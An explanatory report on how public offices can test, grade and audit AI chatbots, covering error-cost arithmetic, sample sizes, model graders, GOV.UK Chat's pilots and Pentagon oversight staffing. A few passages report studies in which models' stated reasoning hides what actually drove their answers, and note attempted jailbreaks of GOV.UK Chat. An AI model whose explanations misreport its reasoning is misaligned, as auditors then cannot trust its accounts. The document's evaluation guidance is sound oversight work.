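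Next, the office estimates what each kind of failure costs. A wrong answer might cost $200 on average in claims wrongly paid or refused. An abstention might cost $10, because a clerk then has to look up the answer. The model should therefore answer only when its chance of being wrong, multiplied by $200, is less than $10, which means when it is more than 95% confident. In the scoring scheme that Kalai and colleagues propose, a wrong answer would lose 19 points. Two imaginary models show the difference this makes over 1,000 questions:

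| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Cost of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 950 | 40 | 10 | $8,100 |
| Model B | 850 | 10 | 140 | $3,400 |

Model A is more accurate but costs more than twice as much.

The first set of test questions should be a random sample of those staff asked over the past year, with names removed. Only a random sample lets the office estimate how often the model will be wrong in ordinary use. A second set should contain difficult questions, including some about recently changed rules, some that rest on a false premise, and some the regulations do not answer. The office should report the two scores separately. Two people who know the regulations should write the correct answers independently and settle their disagreements before they see any model's output, because a fluent answer may sway them.

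Test questions are hard to keep secret when a vendor hosts the model on its own computers, because the vendor receives every question the office sends. Vought suggests that agencies consider a test environment on their own networks. An office without one can replace some of the questions each time it runs the test.

Graders should mark each answer as right, partly right, wrong or an abstention, and record whether the cited passage supports it. An abstention should earn full credit when the regulations do not cover the question.

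Clerks should take the same test without the model, and the graders should not know who wrote which answer. If the clerks get 2% wrong, having them handle all 1,000 questions costs $10,000 in time and $4,000 in errors. Model B is much cheaper, even with about $560 added for the clerks' mistakes on the questions it passes to them. The office should also test clerks working with the model, since they may accept its wrong suggestions or reject its good ones.

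Comparing an AI tool with existing tools can show that it is not worth keeping. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) tried a tool that searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts, but dropped it in January 2023 because it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the extra cost. The example comes from *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

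Finally, the office has to repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the model, or when its own staff change the regulations, standing instructions or search software. Vought encourages agencies to require that a new version meet the performance standard before it goes live, or that the vendor restore the old one if it fails. Small differences between versions may be due to chance. Suppose a new version corrects 8 of the old one's mistakes and makes 14 new ones. Two equally good versions would produce a split at least that unfavourable to the new one about 14% of the time, so the office would need to test more questions before rejecting the update.

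### Using a model as the grader

An expert who takes five minutes per answer needs about 83 hours to grade 1,000 answers, so many developers use a second model as the grader. This works best when the grader has a reference answer, because it then mostly has to check whether two short texts agree. Grading a long summary without a reference answer requires much the same judgement as writing one, and a grader that learned the same myth or outdated rule as the tested model will mark the mistake as correct.

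*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. It also found that model graders tended to favour longer answers and that the order of the answers sometimes affected their judgements. Newer graders are probably better, but the study measured which answer people preferred rather than which was correct.

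Even a fairly good grader gives misleading results when errors are rare. Suppose it misses 20% of wrong answers and wrongly fails 2% of right ones. If a model gets 10 answers in 1,000 wrong, the grader will catch 8 of them and also fail about 20 correct answers, so it will report an error rate of 2.8% when the true rate is 1%. The office can correct for this with

true error rate = (*r* − *f*) / (1 − *m* − *f*)

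where *r* is the rate the grader reports, *f* is the share of right answers it fails and *m* is the share of wrong answers it misses. However, the result depends heavily on *f*. If *f* is really 1%, the same reported rate of 2.8% means that the true rate is about 2.3%.

Experts can read the 28 answers the grader failed and remove the false alarms. But an expert who reads a random 100 of the 972 answers it passed has only about a 20% chance of finding either of the two errors it missed. A model grader is therefore useful for comparing versions during development, when large differences matter most. An office that needs to show a very low error rate should have people grade the final test.

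### How many answers to check

If a model's true error rate is *p*, the chance that it answers all *n* randomly chosen questions correctly is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For an error rate of 1% and 300 questions, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A model that answers all 300 correctly could still have an error rate of 1% or more, but a model with an error rate that high would get a perfect score at most about 5% of the time. Statisticians would therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%.

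In general, the number of error-free answers needed is about 3/*p*. Finding even one error raises it considerably, as these approximate figures show:

| Wrong answers found | To show a rate below 5% | Below 1% | Below 0.1% | Below 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 300 | 3,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 95 | 475 | 4,750 | 475,000 |
| 3 | 155 | 775 | 7,750 | 775,000 |

These are minimums, and a good model can easily fail a test of that size. A model with a true error rate of 0.5% would answer 300 questions without a mistake only about 22% of the time. An office that wants to avoid rejecting such a model should use a larger test and allow some errors.

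The arithmetic is also valid only if the questions are independent and resemble future work. Three hundred questions about the same ten rules provide much less evidence than three hundred about different rules.

### Five nines

At the DEF CON conference in August 2023, Craig Martell said he needed "five nines" (99.999%) of correctness from a model when a soldier in the field asks it how to set up new equipment, because a wrong instruction about which part to connect could cause an explosion. He was probably not setting one standard for every use, since VentureBeat reported the remark along with his call for acceptability conditions.

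No practical test can show that a model achieves five nines, an error rate below one in 100,000, on open-ended questions. Such a test would need about 300,000 error-free answers. At ten minutes each, experts would need 50,000 hours to check them, or roughly 28 years of one person's work, and they would have to start again with each new version of the model. The experts would also have to be almost perfect. If they wrongly marked one correct answer in 1,000 as an error, they would report about 300 errors for a faultless model.

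Five nines is still a reasonable estimate of what the task requires. Checking an answer is worthwhile when the chance of an error, multiplied by the cost of that error, is more than the cost of the check. Some invented but plausible costs give very different limits:

| Task | Cost of a wrong answer | Cost of a check | Error rate above which checking pays | Error-free answers needed to stop checking |
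|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting a letter | $10 | $1 | 10% | 30 |
| Answering a travel question | $200 | $10 | 5% | 60 |
| Refusing a benefit | $5,000 | $20 | 0.4% | 750 |
| Explaining how to connect explosive equipment | $10 million | $100 | 0.001% | 300,000 |

An office could certify a model for the first two tasks with a few days of testing and afterwards check only a sample of the answers. It could also afford to test 750 benefit refusals, but besides the money saved, it would have to consider that a claimant may have a legal right to reasons that a person takes responsibility for. The table is also based on the assumption that checkers catch every error, and experiments on automation bias make that doubtful.

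Soldiers in the field usually have no expert at hand to check each answer. It is safer for engineers to write and check the instructions once, and for the model only to find the right page, which the soldier then reads in full. Every soldier who opens the page benefits from the engineers' check, and a soldier is more likely to notice a page about the wrong equipment than one wrong connection in a fluent paragraph written by the model.

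Testing also cannot certify a model for work that differs from the test. This year's travel questions will look much like last year's, but an intelligence analyst may ask about a coup that began that morning. The model's score on old reports is weak evidence of how it will handle reports about the coup, so the analyst should check every claim that matters.

Reports to Congress also need a full check, because each one is different. Emil Michael said a model could cut the work on a report from 200 hours to five, according to Fortune (2026). If a report contains 400 factual claims and each takes ten minutes to trace to a record, checking all of them would take about 67 hours. The office would still save roughly 128 hours, so on Michael's figures it has little excuse for skipping the check.

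### GOV.UK Chat

Britain's Government Digital Service has tested GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot that answers the public's questions about tax, benefits, visas and other services. It runs on Anthropic's Claude models and retrieves material only from guidance on the government's website. In two pilots, more than 10,000 people asked it roughly 26,000 questions. Its accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest measurement to 90%, according to the agency's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). It answered 88% of the questions within its scope.

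Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes a method much like the travel office's test. It lists six criteria, including whether an answer is correct, is complete and follows the retrieved pages. A model grades answers during development, and specialists from several departments also review them. The team reads conversation logs to find out what went wrong, and software flags live answers that a person should examine. When the website has no full answer, the chatbot may give a partial one or none.

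The 90% accuracy figure does not separate incomplete answers from false ones. Assessors counted an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards of published guidance, and many of the answers they marked inaccurate dealt with only part of the question. The team has not published the share of answers that were false or stated which sample the figure comes from. If it comes from the 1,338 answers reviewed in the second pilot, the margin of error is less than two percentage points either way.

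If the 90% applies to the answers given, about 79% of the questions within the chatbot's scope received a fully accurate answer (0.88 × 0.90). The team found that the chatbot did better than popular consumer assistants on questions about government. Some users said it had saved them a phone call, but the team did not publish a comparison with call-centre staff, so the results don't show whether they got better or worse information than they would have by phoning.

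The pilots also recorded 508 attempts to trick the chatbot into giving a harmful or inappropriate answer, and all of them failed. By the arithmetic above, that would put the success rate below about 0.6%. But this assumes that future attackers will resemble the people in the pilots, and a determined attacker will keep trying new methods until one works.

GOV.UK Chat became available in the government's app on 26 March 2026. Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports that by mid-May more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions, and that the chatbot's performance matched the pilot's. At the pilot's rate, up to about 1,300 answers fell short in some way. The chatbot links to the source guidance and tells users when to check it, which leaves the final check to the public. That is reasonable for someone who wants to know where to start with childcare support,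 but it would not be enough if an official used the same answers to decide a claim.

### Tracing one answer

Testing shows how often a system fails, but when someone disputes a particular answer, an auditor needs to know how that answer came about. Suppose a clerk at a supply depot asks how long to keep visitor logs, and someone later notices that the answer was wrong. A good log would contain the following:

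| Record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | The clerk's exact words, with the time and the clerk's name |
| Model | The exact version and its settings |
| Standing instructions | Version 14, which tells the model to answer only from the documents supplied |
| Documents retrieved | Page 12 of the records schedule, 2021 edition, and page 4 of a security handbook |
| Original output | Six years, citing page 12 of the schedule |
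| Reviewer | A records officer, who approved the answer after 20 seconds |
| Correction | Two years, citing the 2025 edition, made three weeks later |

The auditor opens page 12 of the 2021 edition and finds that it does require six years. The model read the page correctly, but its answer was wrong because the office had left an outdated edition in the collection. If page 12 had said two years, the model would have misread it. If the search had never returned the schedule, the model would have invented the citation, contrary to its instructions. The clerk would have seen the same wrong answer in each case, but removing an outdated document would not stop a model from misreading current ones.

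The office can then search the log for every other answer that cited page 12 and correct those too. Without the log, it would have to wait for each depot to find its own mistake, and by then some may have kept personal information for years longer than the rules allow.

If staff can add log entries but not alter existing ones, the log is strong evidence of what the system received, what it produced and who approved the output. The log does not show that the answer was right or that the reviewer opened page 12, although an approval after 20 seconds suggests the reviewer did not open it. It also does not prove that the model relied on the page, because the model may have learned the six-year rule in training.

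An auditor can test that last point by changing the page to require nine years and running the question again. If the model now answers "nine years" in all ten runs, it is relying on the page. If it keeps answering "six years", it is probably relying on its training. The auditor needs the same version of the model for this test, and vendors regularly withdraw old versions. Vought tells agencies to ensure that the components needed to operate and monitor a system stay available for as long as necessary, so agencies have grounds to require continued access to that version in the contract.

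The model's own explanation of why it said six years would be much weaker evidence than the log, though easier to get. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, including when it was wrong, and wrote plausible explanations that almost never mentioned the pattern.

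Newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the answer can depend on that text, but the text may omit things that influenced the answer. Anthropic researchers found in 2025 that when a hint in the question had changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Anthropic has since replaced that model, and the rate may be higher now. An office should still keep the written reasoning, since it may show errors that an auditor can check against the documents, such as a misread table.

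Vought defines explainability as an agency's ability to provide "evidence or reasons" for a system's output. An agency could give the model's own explanation as reasons, but only records like those in the log would be evidence.

An adversary who obtained a complete log of what staff ask a military chatbot would see what the department is working on, so the log needs at least as much protection as the documents it refers to.

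### Who does the testing?

Martell, now chief technology officer at the defence company Lockheed Martin, has complained that industry "has kind of punted the evaluation" of AI to its customers. According to Aerospace America, he told an aerospace conference that nobody would deliver a fighter jet and leave the buyer to find out whether it worked. Vendors do test their models, but they cannot test every customer's task, so the agency will always have to do some of the testing itself.

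Many agencies are not ready to test and audit models. For an April 2026 report, GAO examined 13 AI acquisitions at four agencies, chosen for variety rather than as a representative sample, and interviewed officials there and at the Department of Commerce. Officials at all five agencies had trouble deciding how to test AI before and after buying it. Those at NIST, which is part of Commerce, said that well-defined universal tests do not exist because AI services are so varied and complex. A universal test would be a poor substitute for a task-specific one, but without one each office has to write its own tests, and all five agencies reported a shortage of specialists such as data scientists. A VA team that automates parts of benefits claims struggled even to write criteria for choosing a vendor.

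The type of contract can also prevent testing. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) needed generative AI quickly to help communities write plans for reducing damage from disasters, so it used an existing contract. That limited the terms it could add, and officials said they could not require the vendor to test the system after the award. By February 2026 FEMA had retired the system. FEMA staff had also noticed that another model, which assessed storm damage from aerial images, had difficulty distinguishing types of dwelling, but they did not document the problem for other offices that might use the same contract.

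GSA has done better with USAi, a platform that gives agencies access to several companies' chatbots. Its staff run leading models through the same performance tests over time, partly to find out whether new versions are worth their often much higher prices. An agency can use the results to narrow the choice, then test two or three models on its own questions. Maven, a military programme that finds possible targets in images, gave small contracts to several vendors and tested their products before committing to larger purchases. GAO recommended that the Defense Department, GSA, VA and the Department of Homeland Security require staff to record and share such lessons, and all four agreed.

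In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees operational testing of the Pentagon's weapons, to shrink from 126 civilian positions (106 of them filled) to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*. The office removed 90 of the 173 programmes on its oversight list, some because they had been cancelled or merged and others because it decided they no longer needed oversight. Staff told auditors that they each now had more programmes to oversee, sometimes in fields they did not know, and that troops were more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults (GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026)).

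Hegseth said the changes would remove redundant work and save $300 million a year. Staffing has since partly recovered, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. The office oversees weapons tests, so the cuts probably have little effect on a chatbot that fills in travel forms. They would matter more if the department built a language model into a weapon or targeting system.

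A different office is responsible for making the department's AI safe and trustworthy. By February 2026, it had filled only three of its ten authorised positions (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). The department had by then reported 378 uses of AI. The three employees do not have to test all of these, because the central office writes guidance and the military services and defence agencies carry it out (GAO, *Artificial Intelligence*, 14 October 2026).

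However, the services' own arrangements are uneven. GAO asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Seven said they would continuously monitor the system's output after deployment, and three did not know whether anyone would, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The Air Force also reported a lack of transparency about the data or design of vendors' proprietary models (Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026)).

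The department agreed with both of GAO's October recommendations, which were to address the office's staffing needs and to write a charter for a coordinating council that had stopped meeting for several months. But its officials had told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while restructuring the office. Andrew Mapes, a senior official there, has defended the wider reorganisation as a chance "to move much more quickly" (Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026)). Faster delivery would also bring more new models and versions to test.
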